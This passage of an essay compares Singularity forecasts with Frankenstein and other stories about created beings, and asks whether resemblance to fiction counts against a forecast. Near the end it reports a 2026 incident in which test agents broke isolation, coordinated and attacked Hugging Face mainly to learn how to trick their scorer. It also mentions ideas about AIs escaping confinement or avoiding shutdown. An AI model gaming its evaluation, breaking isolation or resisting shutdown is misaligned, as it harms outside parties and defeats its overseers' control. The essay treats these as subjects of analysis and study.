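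Sam Altman's essay is less clear than Amodei's about what could slow progress. He suggested that AI might soon do a decade's research in a year, or even in a month, which would lead to very different futures. A few months later, in "Abundant Intelligence", he gave more attention to one bottleneck, computing capacity, and proposed a factory that could add a gigawatt of AI computing every week. By July 2026 he was saying that the singularity had arrived. He has also co-founded Merge Labs, a company that aims to build brain interfaces, so he has not given up the older promise that humans will merge with machines.

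Amodei's promises are easier to test than Kurzweil's because he names diseases, gives a time frame, and says what might get in the way. That matters because he, like Altman, runs a company that sells AI.

### The promises as a form of religious hope

The promises are eternal life, freedom from want and a new kind of body, and many writers have noticed their resemblance to religion. The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the fullest case in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, he argued, people feel out of place in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and hope to enter it in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the flaw is biology and the purified body is a computer program. Geraci also thought these promises helped win money and prestige for research,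 which fits Nordmann's complaint about funding.

Krüger separates two groups that people often confuse. Transhumanists want to improve human beings, while the writers he calls posthumanists, including Moravec and Kurzweil, expect machines to continue progress in our place. He says human immortality is only a welcome side effect for the posthumanists. The religious reading fits some of them very closely. For example, the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed the Omega Point theory, identifies the final state of the universe with God.

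Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, from about 2014, calls the Singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. It argues that believers rely only on faith because AI was producing only specialised systems. That was reasonable evidence at the time, but it is now badly out of date.

Transhumanists answer that they rely on evidence and engineering instead of the supernatural. The Transhumanist FAQ, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom edited, accepts that transhumanism may serve some of the purposes of a religion but denies that it is one. In 1999 Yudkowsky asked people to keep the Singularity strictly separate from religious ideas, although Krüger notes that the same document promised "the true Utopia" and endless life. In his essay, Amodei criticises people who talk about AI like prophets leading others to salvation, and says it is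 dangerous to see practical goals in religious terms.

Part of the religious reading can be tested. If the hope of personal rescue drove the forecasts, people would tend to predict the great change shortly before they expect to die. Kurzweil, born in 1948, fits this fairly well, since he would be 84 in 2032. But in 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a large set of predictions about human-level AI and found no such pattern. The most common forecast, just over a third of the total, was that it lay about 15 to 25 years ahead. Wishful thinking may still affect particular promises, but fear of death doesn't seem to explain the dates in general. Whether a forecast would be false because it came from hope is a separate question.

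## The Frankenstein plot and how closely the Singularity follows it

Writers who see religion in the Singularity mostly have its promises in mind. Those who see Frankenstein are thinking of people losing control of what they made. The comparison is only worth testing if the plot has a definition that some texts could fail to meet. Here it has five elements:

1. An ambitious maker attempts something nobody has done before.
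2. The result is a being with a will of its own.
3. The maker loses control of it.
4. The maker comes to harm.
5. The story carries a moral about overreaching.

The first four describe an accident, and the fifth makes it a warning.

### What Shelley wrote and what people remember

In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, a student called Victor Frankenstein builds a body from parts of corpses, brings it to life and runs from the room in horror. The creature learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family, but when he asks for their friendship, they drive him away. He kills Victor's young brother, then begs Victor to make him a companion. Victor starts making one but tears her apart, and the creature kills Victor's best friend and his bride.

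Kakoudaki (2018), in *Unmaking People*, points out that the creature blames his misery on rejection, never on how Victor made him. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor, and he promises to be good again if Victor makes him happy. On this reading, Victor's great fault comes after the experiment, when he abandons someone he could have taught.

In the popular version of Frankenstein, making the creature is itself the crime. Hageman (2013), in *Dismembering the Cautionary Cliché*, quotes the scholar Marilyn Butler, who says most people take the name "Frankenstein" to mean, among other things, "don't get too clever with technology". He also quotes the novelist Brian Aldiss, who guessed in 1973 that not one in a thousand people who knew the story had read the book.

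Kakoudaki connects the popular moral with the 1831 edition, which Shelley revised in a more Christian spirit, but goes too far in saying that the moral is absent from the 1818 text. In 1818 Victor already warns an explorer "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", though on his deathbed he partly takes this back, saying that someone else may succeed where he failed. The warning also comes from a man who would rather blame his ambition than his conduct. The 1831 introduction isn't entirely clear either. Shelley writes that any attempt to mock the Creator's work would be "supremely frightful", but as Hageman notes, Shelley's next sentence attributes the fright to the maker's terror at his own success and doesn't mention God.

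The theatre had simplified the story before Shelley revised it. In Richard Brinsley Peake's 1823 play, *Presumption*, the creature couldn't speak. The 1931 film gave him a criminal's brain. ANU Reporter contrasts Boris Karloff's monster in that film, who can barely put two words together, with the sensitive and articulate one in the book. These changes remove the neglect from the story, because a mute creature can't complain about how people treat him, and one with a criminal's brain seems dangerous from the start.

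The novel also implies that people who build an AI should look after it, while the popular version implies that they shouldn't build it.

### The golem, the robots and Asimov's reply

The Jewish legend of the golem is older than *Frankenstein*. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Musa Giuliano, 2020) recounts the best-known version, in which a rabbi of Prague makes a man of clay and brings him to life by writing the name of God, or the Hebrew word *emet* (truth), on his forehead. It also cites the scholar Brian Lancaster, who holds that the golem of the early legends was neither a servant nor a danger.

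Both ideas appear in a short version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808. The golem does the housework and grows a little every day. One owner lets his golem grow until he can't reach its forehead, so he tells it to take off his boots. When it bends down, he rubs out the first letter of the word on its forehead, which leaves *met*, "dead". The golem turns back into clay, which falls on the man and crushes him. The maker loses control and dies, although the golem obeys every order and wants nothing.

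Musa Giuliano calls *Frankenstein* a modern retelling of this legend, but he gives no evidence that Shelley knew it.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) turned the single creature into a product. The play also introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In Asimov's summary, in *Wonderful Worlds of SciFi Vol 9*, a man named Rossum mass-produces artificial workers to give people a better life, and the workers rebel and wipe out humanity. In the play itself, the founder wants to prove that God is unnecessary, but the engineer who takes over the invention wants cheap labour. The ambition therefore belongs to a company and its customers, though everyone is punished for it.

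Isaac Asimov came to find this kind of story unbearable. In his introduction to *The Complete Robot*, he says that most of the robot stories he read as a teenager were "Robot-as-Menace", and a smaller number were "Robot-as-Pathos", in which people mistreat lovable robots. He called the fear of humanlike machines the "Frankenstein complex". But his own summary of Shelley's novel describes revenge for neglect, so the name fits the popular version of the story better than the book.

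Asimov responded by treating robots as engineered products with safety features. Under his Three Laws, first set out in the story "Runaround" (1942), a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. Many of his plots therefore treat a loss of control as a fault that someone has to diagnose.

Jack Williamson soon wrote a story, "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which such rules work too well and the machines, like the golem, never rebel. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) summarises how the machines, ordered "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", end up interfering in every part of life and lobotomising people who resist. (lukeprog is the pen name of Luke Muehlhauser, who ran an institute devoted to the dangers of AI.)

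### Promise and catastrophe in one story

Stories about AI contain hopes as well as fears. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts the main hopes and fears into four pairs.

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
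| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

In each pair, which side applies depends on whether people control the machines. An army of machines gives its owner power while it obeys orders, but becomes a threat once it stops. A machine that does all the work is a comfort mainly to people who still decide what it does.

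Two researchers grouped the works in the survey by their own judgement, and others might have grouped them differently. The survey also isn't an independent test of whether forecasts resemble fiction, because its material included forecasts. They cite the film *Wall-E*, a White House report on AI and two of Kurzweil's books, among other works. But the pairs are useful for reading the Singularity literature, where the hope and the fear often come from the same mechanism.

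The clearest example is an early version of the intelligence explosion in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), in which people would hand over all the problems of science to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought that whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. A machine powerful enough to solve all the problems of science would probably be powerful enough to exterminate people, so it's hard to believe in his utopia without taking extermination seriously.

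Keeping control doesn't always prevent what people fear, however. In Vinge's account, immortality leads to a loss of identity even if everything goes to plan. He thought that a mind which lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop", while one that did grow might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

Enthusiasts and pessimists therefore share most of a story and disagree mainly about who is in control at the end. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a hostile blog post from West Coast Stat Views, calls their quarrel a sectarian one between people who all expect language models to gain godlike powers. The post is right about the shared story, but unfair to those on either side who argue from other kinds of AI.

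### Four texts against the plot

This comparison covers Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, Vinge's 1993 essay, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds an AI far more intelligent than people, using anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone. In the table, "partly" means that a text presents the element only as a possibility or in a weaker form.

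| Element | Good (1965) | Vinge (1993) | Kurzweil (2005) | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious maker | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Being with a will of its own | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Loss of control | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Harm to the maker | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Moral about overreaching | No | No | No | Partly |

If "partly" counts as half a point, Yudkowsky and Soares score 4.5 out of 5, Vinge scores 3, and Good and Kurzweil score 2.5 each. Another reader might change several of these scores by half a point, but would probably still put Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book well ahead.

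Vinge gets only half a point for the maker because he blames competition more than anyone's ambition. He argues that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because a country that banned a useful machine would only ensure that someone else got it first.

The last row matters most because it contains the warning. In the first sentence of his paper, Good claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which is nearly the opposite of the Frankenstein moral. Kurzweil also reverses the moral. According to Musa Giuliano, Kurzweil approvingly quotes the writer Ramez Naam's claim that "playing God" is the highest expression of human nature. Naam now disputes forecasts of rapid AI progress.

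Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop trying to build superhuman AI because they think nobody knows how to give it the goals its makers intend, and that ordinary training will give it different ones. They don't think that making a mind is a trespass. Their view also conflicts with Shelley's 1818 version, since it implies that Victor could have been a devoted parent and still have lost control.

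The charge of retelling Frankenstein fits the people who warn about superhuman AI much better than it fits Kurzweil, a frequent target of it. Good's writing also moved closer to the Frankenstein plot over his career. By 1970, according to lukeprog's quotations, he was explaining why people couldn't just switch the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who didn't fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. In 1998, James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his famous first sentence should be "extinction".

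### Where the plot does not fit

Nothing in the plot of *Frankenstein* corresponds to the vertical curve. Shelley's creature never designs a better creature, and Heinlein's line 4 and von Foerster's population equation describe growth that involves no created being. The criticism therefore applies to the intelligence explosion and to worries about control, but hardly at all to the other meanings of "singularity".

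Good makes the machine's docility a condition for a good result, but he doesn't predict that the machine will fail to meet it. His 1962 essay is much closer to Asimov than to Shelley, because it treats the machine's will as a practical nuisance. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, he says, but people could get round this by letting it improve itself. He wanted a single such machine under the control of the United Nations, in case several came into conflict.

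If people become the superhuman beings through the merger Kurzweil predicts, no separate creature exists to escape from them. Vinge also thought the best outcome would be for humans to become their own successors. But a merger doesn't guarantee control. In Robert Louis Stevenson's *Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (1886), the maker experiments on himself and loses control of what he becomes. Vinge had a similar concern and wondered whether a being built from scratch might be gentler than one that had evolved to compete. One of his early readers objected that improving individual people would create "a rather sinister elite".

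The Singularity story differs most from Frankenstein in motive. Shelley's creature kills because he is lonely and angry. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, expected the danger to come from indifference, because people need scarce resources to survive and an AI could want the same resources for something else. It dismissed the idea of a robot rebellion driven by resentment as "the stuff of science fiction". Musa Giuliano quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the argument, that the AI neither hates nor loves you but can find another use for your atoms. West Coast Stat Views is therefore wrong to include vengefulness among the traits that believers expect of a superintelligence.

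However, this argument resembles other old stories. In 1964 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, compared learning machines to magic, which gives people what they ask for rather than what they meant. His example was "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He said a machine told to win a war game would win it even if that destroyed its own side, unless the definition of victory included survival. Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that makes paperclips until nothing else is left follows the same pattern.

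A critic can therefore accuse the same argument of retelling "The Monkey's Paw" instead of Frankenstein. With enough old stories to choose from, almost any account of a new technology will match one of them, so a match shows less about an argument than it first seems to. Musa Giuliano notes that people have also applied the sorcerer's apprentice, who starts a spell he can't stop, to genetic engineering, nuclear power and politics.

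One passage in the novel resembles current arguments about AI more than the popular version of the plot does. Victor destroys the unfinished companion he is making for the creature because he fears that the two will breed "a race of devils" and endanger humanity. He stops because of a small chance of an enormous loss. No such race appears, but the creature takes revenge by killing Victor's friend and his wife. Readers still disagree about whether Victor was right.

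### Whether the idea came from fiction

A shared plot doesn't prove that one text influenced another. Two people who think about a machine more intelligent than its makers may independently imagine the same few outcomes. To show influence, you need some sign that the later writer knew the earlier work and took something from it.

There is such a sign for the worry about control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might be more intelligent than people, who would then feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still turn off its power. In another talk that year, Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*", a satirical novel from 1872. The timeline by lukeprog quotes this sentence but cuts it off just before Butler's name.

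Butler's novel grew out of a newspaper article he published in 1863, which applied Darwin's theory to machines. He argued that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves and would in time become "the inferior race", though he may have been half joking. One of the founders of computing later took up the idea from the novel in a lecture.

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war and may have learned of the idea from him. After describing the last invention and the need to keep it docile, Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", but he didn't name any authors.

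The origin of the explosion itself is less clear. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), in which machines learn to design their own offspring and humanity dies out. The story appeared thirty years before Good's first version, but Good may not have read it. The idea also had a source in mathematics. In lectures in 1949, John von Neumann argued that machines above a certain level of complexity could build machines more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive".

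The timeline by lukeprog (Luke Muehlhauser) credits fiction with several other ideas. Its thirteen entries run from 1863 to 1993, and four are about a play, a story or a novel. One is Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), about a program that fakes its own death to grow in secret. Muehlhauser takes the dangers of AI seriously and has no obvious reason to exaggerate novelists' contribution to the subject. But he records who published an idea first, not where later writers found it.

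Some critics credit the idea to Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious. West Coast Stat Views dates the story to the January 1965 issue of *Playboy* and calls it one of the earliest examples of an idea that has since become almost a religious movement. Good can't have used it as a source, because he finished his first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to his own note quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Vinge's suggestion that large computer networks might "wake up" is closer to Clarke's plot, but Vinge doesn't cite the story. Despite its title, the story doesn't fully follow the Frankenstein plot, because nobody in it sets out to make a mind.

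Vinge's debt to fiction is the easiest to document. He had been writing science fiction since the mid-1960s, and ten of the 32 entries in his 1993 list of sources are fiction, two of them his own stories. He cites Greg Bear's "Blood Music" for its picture of the world changing within hours, and Frank Herbert's *Dune* for its law against machines that resemble the human mind. He mentions Asimov's laws mainly to argue against them. He thinks any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

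These stories are illustrations, and the essay's main arguments don't depend on them. Vinge bases his dates on trends in computer hardware. To argue that people couldn't safely confine a superhuman machine, he asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of your own time, he says, you could surely think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free.

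The idea of a horizon owes more to his career as a fiction writer. His difficulty in setting believable stories far in the future was part of the evidence for this meaning of "singularity".

Musa Giuliano gathers what AI researchers have said about their reading. When Robert Geraci visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, people brought up science fiction in nearly every conversation, usually unprompted, though few thought their field had come directly from it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, said that after reading "Runaround" he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. Yudkowsky named Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* as the starting point for his proposal to give an AI the goals people would choose if they knew more and had thought for longer.

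Researchers have also influenced fiction. Minsky and Good both advised on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose murderous computer HAL is now one of the first examples people mention in discussions of dangerous AI.

This is good evidence that fiction drew people into the field and gave them examples to think with. It is much weaker evidence that the forecast came from fiction, since a novel can interest researchers in a subject without being the source of their conclusions. Very little of the evidence points to Shelley. Turing named Butler, Minsky and Vinge named Asimov, and *Frankenstein* isn't among the ten works of fiction on Vinge's list.

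## Whether resemblance to a story counts against a forecast

Even if critics could show that people got the idea of the Singularity from fiction, it would be unclear what follows, because writers use *Frankenstein* for opposite purposes. Some take the novel as a warning, which assumes that the danger could be real, while others take the resemblance as a sign that the danger is imaginary.

### Frankenstein as a warning

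The physicist Marcelo Gleiser uses Frankenstein to argue for a worldwide effort to regulate research that creates new life or fundamentally changes existing life, including gene editing (13.7 Cosmos & Culture, 2018). He argues that nobody can take back a scientific idea once it is out, so someone with doubtful morals will pursue it. Gleiser also calls extrapolations like Kurzweil's "extremely superficial". His objection, which doesn't rely on the novel, is that nobody can know how fast technology will advance, because invention doesn't follow a law of mechanics.

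In a lecture, *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction* (Skidelsky, 2024), the economic historian Robert Skidelsky calls the novel "a warning against hubris" that people have ignored. He sees John von Neumann, today's transhumanists and the billionaires who fund their institutes as modern Frankensteins. Some of his details come from later versions of the story. He says that Victor built the creature to serve him and brought it to life with a battery, whereas Shelley's Victor wants a grateful new species and mentions only a "spark of being". Skidelsky also says that von Neumann foresaw machines surpassing people in everything, but Ulam's sentence about his conversation with von Neumann doesn't mention machines.

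Skidelsky's best argument doesn't depend on *Frankenstein*. Transhumanists hope to give a superintelligent machine moral rules before it takes over, but the only rules available are human ones, which are imperfect and conflict with one another. He concludes that nobody can guarantee the machine will be benevolent.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour draws a different lesson. In *Love Your Monsters* (Latour, 2012), he faults Victor for abandoning the creature, not for inventing it. Latour wants people to keep inventing and stay responsible for the unexpected consequences. His essay is about environmental politics and doesn't mention AI, but Scientific American's *As Frankenstein turns 200, can we control our modern monsters?* applies this lesson to Elon Musk, who called AI "our greatest existential threat" while working on a way to move people to Mars.

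Physics World's *Franken physics* objects that an attentive reading of Shelley "wrecks" Latour's interpretation, and notes that Shelley never suggests the creature's brain is abnormal. But that detail seems to support Latour's interpretation, since a creature with a normal brain could have learned how to behave.

Gleiser's reading supports tight control of some research, while Latour's supports more invention, with better care for the inventions afterwards. The novel can't settle which policy is right for AI, and it gives no evidence about how likely a disaster is. Yudkowsky similarly argued in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", that novelists choose events that make a good story, and that readers can end up treating those events almost like real cases. Mentioning *The Terminator* in a discussion of AI adds no evidence, but it can still set the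 starting point for people's estimates.

Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people warning about AI, so he was limiting his own side's arguments as well as his critics'. A film in which machines rebel is not evidence for or against a real rebellion.

### Fiction as a reason for doubt

Teresa Heffernan, a literary scholar, thinks the forecast's origin in fiction matters. In *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023), she says that Turing and Good were the first people in AI to speculate about machines taking over, and that their source was "fiction not science". Turing listed Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence and named it again in a lecture the next year.

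Heffernan argues that Butler was joking. The people in his novel are so afraid of evolving machines that they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, after arguing for several years about a mangle, a device washerwomen used to press laundry. Butler later said that the debate illustrated a "specious misuse of analogy". Heffernan thinks Turing took the analogy literally, and that transhumanists and AI companies have made the same mistake since. She points out that climate scientists were collecting measurements over the same decades.

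Heffernan calls the fear of rogue machines an "irrational anxiety" and a psychological displacement. She argues that people in the industry can't face the damage they do to society and the environment, so they imagine a machine that threatens them instead. She thinks people should analyse fiction rather than treat it as a plan, and she reads *R.U.R.*, for example, as a criticism of automation and profit.

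Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, calls artificial general intelligence (a machine that could do any intellectual task) a "myth". But he mainly disputes assumptions, such as that machines would develop their own goals and that superior calculation would give them unlimited power over the physical world. If these assumptions are false, the forecast fails regardless of where it came from.

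The programmer Maciej Cegłowski also relies on fiction less than his reputation suggests. In his talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he calls the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope", but says that so many people take it seriously that he has to take them seriously. He then sets out the premises he thinks they need:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary arrangement of matter.
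3. Minds far more intelligent than ours are possible.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. It would want to improve itself.

He also objects to the content. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) reports that he denies intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. He says Stephen Hawking was brilliant but couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier.

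(Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* gives long extracts from Cegłowski's argument about when to distrust a persuasive case. He imagines visitors in robes who come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Their arguments seem irrefutable, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. You could assess their arguments, which he calls the inside view, or notice that they look like a cult, which he calls the outside view. He recommends the outside view for AI, because very intelligent people can argue you into almost anything.

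This is sensible advice for someone who can't check the arguments, but it's hard to decide which group the forecasters belong to. The advice implies ignoring them if they belong with doomsday cults, which have always been wrong, and listening if they belong with engineers who warn about their own machines. Cegłowski opens his talk with an example of the second group, the physicists who asked before the first atomic test in 1945 whether the explosion could set the whole atmosphere on fire. They settled the question by calculation, even though it sounded like science fiction. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands machine intelligence that well, so it's harder to be confident of either a disaster or safety.

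### The debunking argument

If the fiction is supposed to count against the forecast itself, the argument needs these premises:

1. The story came before the evidence.
2. People believe the forecast because of the story.
3. They would believe it whether or not it was true.

Together they would show that the belief is unsupported. The philosopher Richard Joyce gives an example. Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that causes this belief. You should stop being sure until you have checked a history book. But Napoleon did lose, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the pill that he won. Rejecting a claim as false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

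Heffernan comes close to the fallacy when she goes from saying that the fear comes from fiction to calling it irrational. More charitably, she may mean that nobody has offered any other support for the fear, since she says fiction "often stands in place of any proof". On that reading, she is making a debunking argument, and each of its premises needs checking.

For the worry about control, the story came before the evidence. Butler wrote about machines taking over in 1863, about eighty years before anyone built an electronic computer. But the vertical curve, at least in von Foerster's version, came from an equation he fitted to population estimates.

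Resemblance to a story isn't much of a fault in a forecast. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, when no physicist knew how to make one. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. He later said he kept his patent secret because he knew from Wells what it would mean. Such a bomb looked practical only after the discovery of fission at the end of 1938. The forecast of atomic bombs was right, even though it first appeared in a story and that story influenced the scientist.

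Heffernan's evidence that people believe the forecast because of the story is that Turing and Good mention fiction. But both also give reasons. In the passage she quotes from his 1951 lecture, Turing says that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He then mentions Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* as a description of what would follow. Turing's reasons may be poor, but you can assess them without having heard of Butler. Good likewise mentions science fiction only after making his argument.

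Belief in the forecast may also have causes other than fiction. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) attributes AI's long history of bold predictions to vague theoretical assumptions, researchers' worldviews and the temptation to profit from the excitement. A financial motive is no better than a novel as a source of belief. The premise that the belief comes from a story probably fits people who have seen *The Terminator* and never read an argument about AI, but it fits the people who made the arguments much less well.

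You can test the premise that believers would accept the forecast whether or not it was true by looking at how they respond to bad news. Part of the record supports the premise. Belief in the forecast persisted after Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century failed, and Kurzweil has postponed longevity escape velocity by three years. If a belief survives every missed deadline, it probably doesn't depend much on evidence.

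But other people who take the forecast seriously do respond to evidence. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, published an estimate of AI's feedback that fell below the threshold for continued acceleration. Their willingness to run a study that could produce an unwelcome result is good evidence against this premise.

The debunking argument therefore works against some believers but not against the forecast as a whole. Once someone offers an equation or a measurement, a critic has to deal with it directly. El Louadi (2025) does this in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examining each step of the argument behind two recent warnings of disaster, which runs from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to machines with lethal goals. Such criticism is also easier to answer than a claim about who read *Erewhon*, because new evidence can strengthen or weaken a particular step.

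### How much the resemblance should count

Resemblance to a story can still be weak evidence against a forecast, if true forecasts resemble stories less often than false ones do. Suppose you give a forecast a 20% chance of being right before you notice the resemblance. If 90% of false forecasts and 80% of true ones resemble an old story, noticing it should lower your estimate to about 18%. If only 30% of true forecasts do, and still 90% of false ones, your estimate should fall to about 8%.

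Nobody knows what percentages of true and false forecasts resemble old stories. The difference is probably small, because almost any forecast about a new technology resembles one. Resemblance would count more against a forecast that shared unusual details with one particular story, such as a creature that demands a companion.

Comfortable forecasts about AI also resemble old stories, so if resemblance to a story counts against fear of AI, it should count against confidence as well. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden serving women who can think and speak, and who help him without trouble. Aladdin's lamp gives its owner a powerful, obedient servant. The idea that AI will remain a harmless tool is therefore at least as old as the idea that it will rebel. Latour calls people's supposed escape from nature through science and technology the "dominant, peculiar story of modernity", and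 thinks it has misled us about how much care our inventions need.

World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) says that tales of AI as Frankenstein's monster emphasize the promise of an "epic" future far more than the danger of destruction. A viewer could come away from the same film with too much fear or too much hope.

The comparison with fiction is most useful as a reason to distrust how plausible a scenario feels. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was in the following year. They asked another group how likely a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The typical estimate for the invasion and the break together was about three times as high as for the break alone,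 0.47% against 0.14%. Adding the invasion improved the story, but it could not have made the forecast more likely, since every case with an invasion and a break is also a case with a break.

Scenarios about the Singularity often have many more steps. In one, a machine reaches human intelligence, improves itself, hides its intentions, escapes and takes over. Each step makes the next seem natural, but each is also one more thing that might not happen. The same is true of Kurzweil's four bridges to a very long life. If a scenario seems convincing mainly because it is easy to picture, that is a reason to lower the estimate of its probability and look at the evidence for each step separately.

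### The July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* says that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI said that agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed" when safeguards were inadequate.

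METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, investigated why the agents joined the attack, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. The agents were taking a computer-security test and wanted a good score. They most often joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

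The incident partly matches the Frankenstein plot, since the agents took major actions that nobody wanted and their makers lost control of them for a time. But the investigators reported nothing like the creature's anger or wish for revenge. The attack hit another company, though it later caused delays and legal trouble for OpenAI. The agents also got their purpose from the test. According to a security expert quoted by TechCentral.ie, researchers had given the agents about 200 impossible tasks, and the agents got round the restrictions instead of failing gracefully.

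Wiener's comparison with "The Monkey's Paw" fits better, because people rewarded agents for high scores, and the agents pursued the score instead of the skill it was meant to measure. Even this comparison fits only partly, because the paw grants its owners' wishes, while the agents broke rules they had been given.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, found the incident more serious than she had expected. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had been wrong about. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, and that they wanted to steal the answers to their tests. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. Records of what the agents did changed her mind, which is evidence against the idea that people in her position would believe the same thing whatever happened.

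She also says that, compared with known cases of cheating six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover. Nobody has a scale for measuring that, so the figure mainly reflects her alarm. She also says the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. A commenter on her post suggests, more simply, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information helped it do so. The two readings describe the agents' motives differently, but either could explain a dangerous attack.

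Cegłowski said in 2016 that the risk from AI was "completely inaccessible to experiment". That is no longer true of loss of control, since the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. It's still true of the risk from a machine far more intelligent than people, because nobody has one to study. The incident shows that AI agents can get out of control without being superintelligent. It doesn't show that people couldn't regain control, or that a more capable system would have the same aims.

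### What the companies did next

Unlike Victor Frankenstein, who ran from his creature, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation, less internet access, closer monitoring and faster pauses when something looked wrong. It later paused some training. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company said on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models with internet access barred.

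Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess models and safeguards inside OpenAI.

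On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks because it wanted stronger safeguards first, and that it would wait longer if they weren't good enough by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident caused the delay, so the delay isn't evidence of another escape. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass human intelligence.

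These decisions are closer to Latour's advice than to Victor's behaviour, though it's too early to say whether they will work. They also require the companies to give something up, which makes them better evidence of real concern than a speech about extinction. But the companies have other interests. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before Amodei's essay, and rules that slow everyone down may benefit a company that is already ahead.

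### What a loss of control says about vertical progress

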